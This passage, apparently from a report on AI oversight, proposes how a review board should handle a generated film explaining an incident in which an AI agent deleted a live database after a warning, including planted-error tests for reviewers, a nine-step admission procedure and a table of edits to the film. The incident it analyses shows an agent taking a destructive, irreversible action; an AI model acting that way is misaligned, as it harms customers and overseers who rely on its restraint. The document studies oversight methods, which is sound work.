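Removing the film after the first viewing prevents repeated viewing, but members will still remember what they saw. Wistrich and colleagues found that even judges often fail to ignore information they know they should ignore. Removing the film also makes false memories of it harder to correct. If one member insists that the warning stayed on the screen for ten seconds, the others need some way to check.

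A sensible compromise is to let any board member ask to see a scene again, as long as the board also looks at the matching log entries and the rival version. A stricter rule is easier to justify for jurors, because they can't question a witness during deliberations, while a board can call the engineer back.

### Testing reviewers with wrong explanations

A company could occasionally give its reviewers an explanation it knows is false and see whether they notice. It could use the altered films proposed earlier for an experiment with trained reviewers. This safeguard is modeled on experiments like the one by Palod and colleagues, in which half the answers were wrong, rather than on court practice, since courts don't plant false evidence to test jurors.

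A handful of tests would say little about an individual. A reviewer who guesses at random will catch at least three of four false explanations 31% of the time. With twelve false explanations and a passing score of nine, the chance of passing by luck is much lower:

$$\sum_{k=9}^{12}\binom{12}{k}\,0.5^{12} \approx 7\%$$

Even a good reviewer, one who catches 80% of false explanations in the long run, would fail this test about 21% of the time.

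A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all twelve planted errors, so the test also has to include accurate explanations and count how many the reviewer rejects. Otherwise it will reward the indiscriminate skepticism that the New Jersey instruction produced. Planted errors may also be cruder than real ones. A company that designs its own test has a reason to make it easy, so an outside auditor could write the test cases. The auditor would have to reveal each one as soon as the reviewer has decided, before anyone acts on the decision.

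Even so, this may be the most useful safeguard, because it can show whether the others work. If reading the log first helps reviewers catch more false films without also rejecting more of the accurate ones, the company should keep that step.

### An admission procedure for the database film

The safeguards work better together, because each covers some of the others' weaknesses. For the film of the deleted database, a board could proceed as follows:

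1. The board suspends the agent's access to live databases, so that a careful review doesn't leave customers at risk.
2. The company states what the film is supposed to explain. It gives an independent examiner the log, the software settings, the agent's instructions, the instructions to the video generator and every rejected version.
3. The examiner lists each event, cause and impression in the film, and marks it as recorded, inferred or invented.
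4. Engineers find out whether the warning reached the model. If it did, they rerun the agent with and without the warning under matching conditions.
5. The examiner orders changes to the film, as a judge can do under Rule 107, and writes a rival account if the evidence still allows one.
6. Board members read the entries around actions 37 and 38. Each privately writes down what probably happened, how sure they are and what remedy they favor.
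7. The members watch the corrected film and the rival version. Half of them see the company's film first.
8. The members write down their conclusions again and explain any change by pointing to evidence.
9. The board discusses the case with the log and the examiner's report, but without the films. It files all the versions with its decision so that a later reviewer can see what the members saw.

The fifth step would change most of the film:

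| Element of the film | Decision | What the board would see |
|---|---|---|
| The warning in the output of action 37 | Keep | The text at its real size, among the lines around it |
| The red light and the warning filling the screen | Remove | A thin outline around the warning, after the board has seen the full output |
| The robot at its desk | Remove | A plain box labeled "agent" |
| The robot turning its head and noticing | Remove | A caption saying whether the warning reached the model, if the engineers know |
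| The hesitation | Relabel | The time between the two log entries, with the note "cause unknown" |
| The choice to ignore the warning | Relabel | One possible explanation, in writing, beside the others |
| The deletion command | Keep | The command at its logged time |
| The database going dark | Relabel | The same image, marked "illustration" |

The engineers' results could change some of these decisions. If the warning never reached the model, the film should not show the agent choosing to ignore it, and the board can understand that the software is at fault without a film. If the agent deleted the database less often in reruns with the warning than in reruns without it, a caption could report both deletion rates, but they still wouldn't justify showing the turn of the head.

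Very little of the original 90 seconds would be left. The company might reasonably decide to show the board two log entries and a diagram instead.

### The cost of caution

The full procedure takes too much staff time to use for every incident. If each incident took 20 hours and a company had 100 incidents a year, the work would occupy one person full time. A company could reserve the procedure for films that make claims about causes or motives, and for decisions that would be hard to reverse. For a plain replay of logged actions, reviewers need only check it against the log and look at which moments it leaves out.

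Banning images would remove their benefits, although it would be easier. Kassin and Dunn's neutral animation, the pixel-art display and the well-chosen replays of ball-collecting agents all helped people judge more accurately. An overseer working from raw logs may miss a problem that a simple timeline would make obvious.

A ban would also not prevent the worst claim in the film. The company could still write in a memo that the agent "noticed the warning and chose to ignore it", and the board would have no more evidence for that sentence than for the robot's turning head. Text can persuade people to accept wrong answers too, as the one-sided arguments in the experiment by Palod and colleagues may have done. A better rule would require anyone who tells a board what an agent noticed, wanted or decided to present the evidence for it, whether in a film or in a memo.
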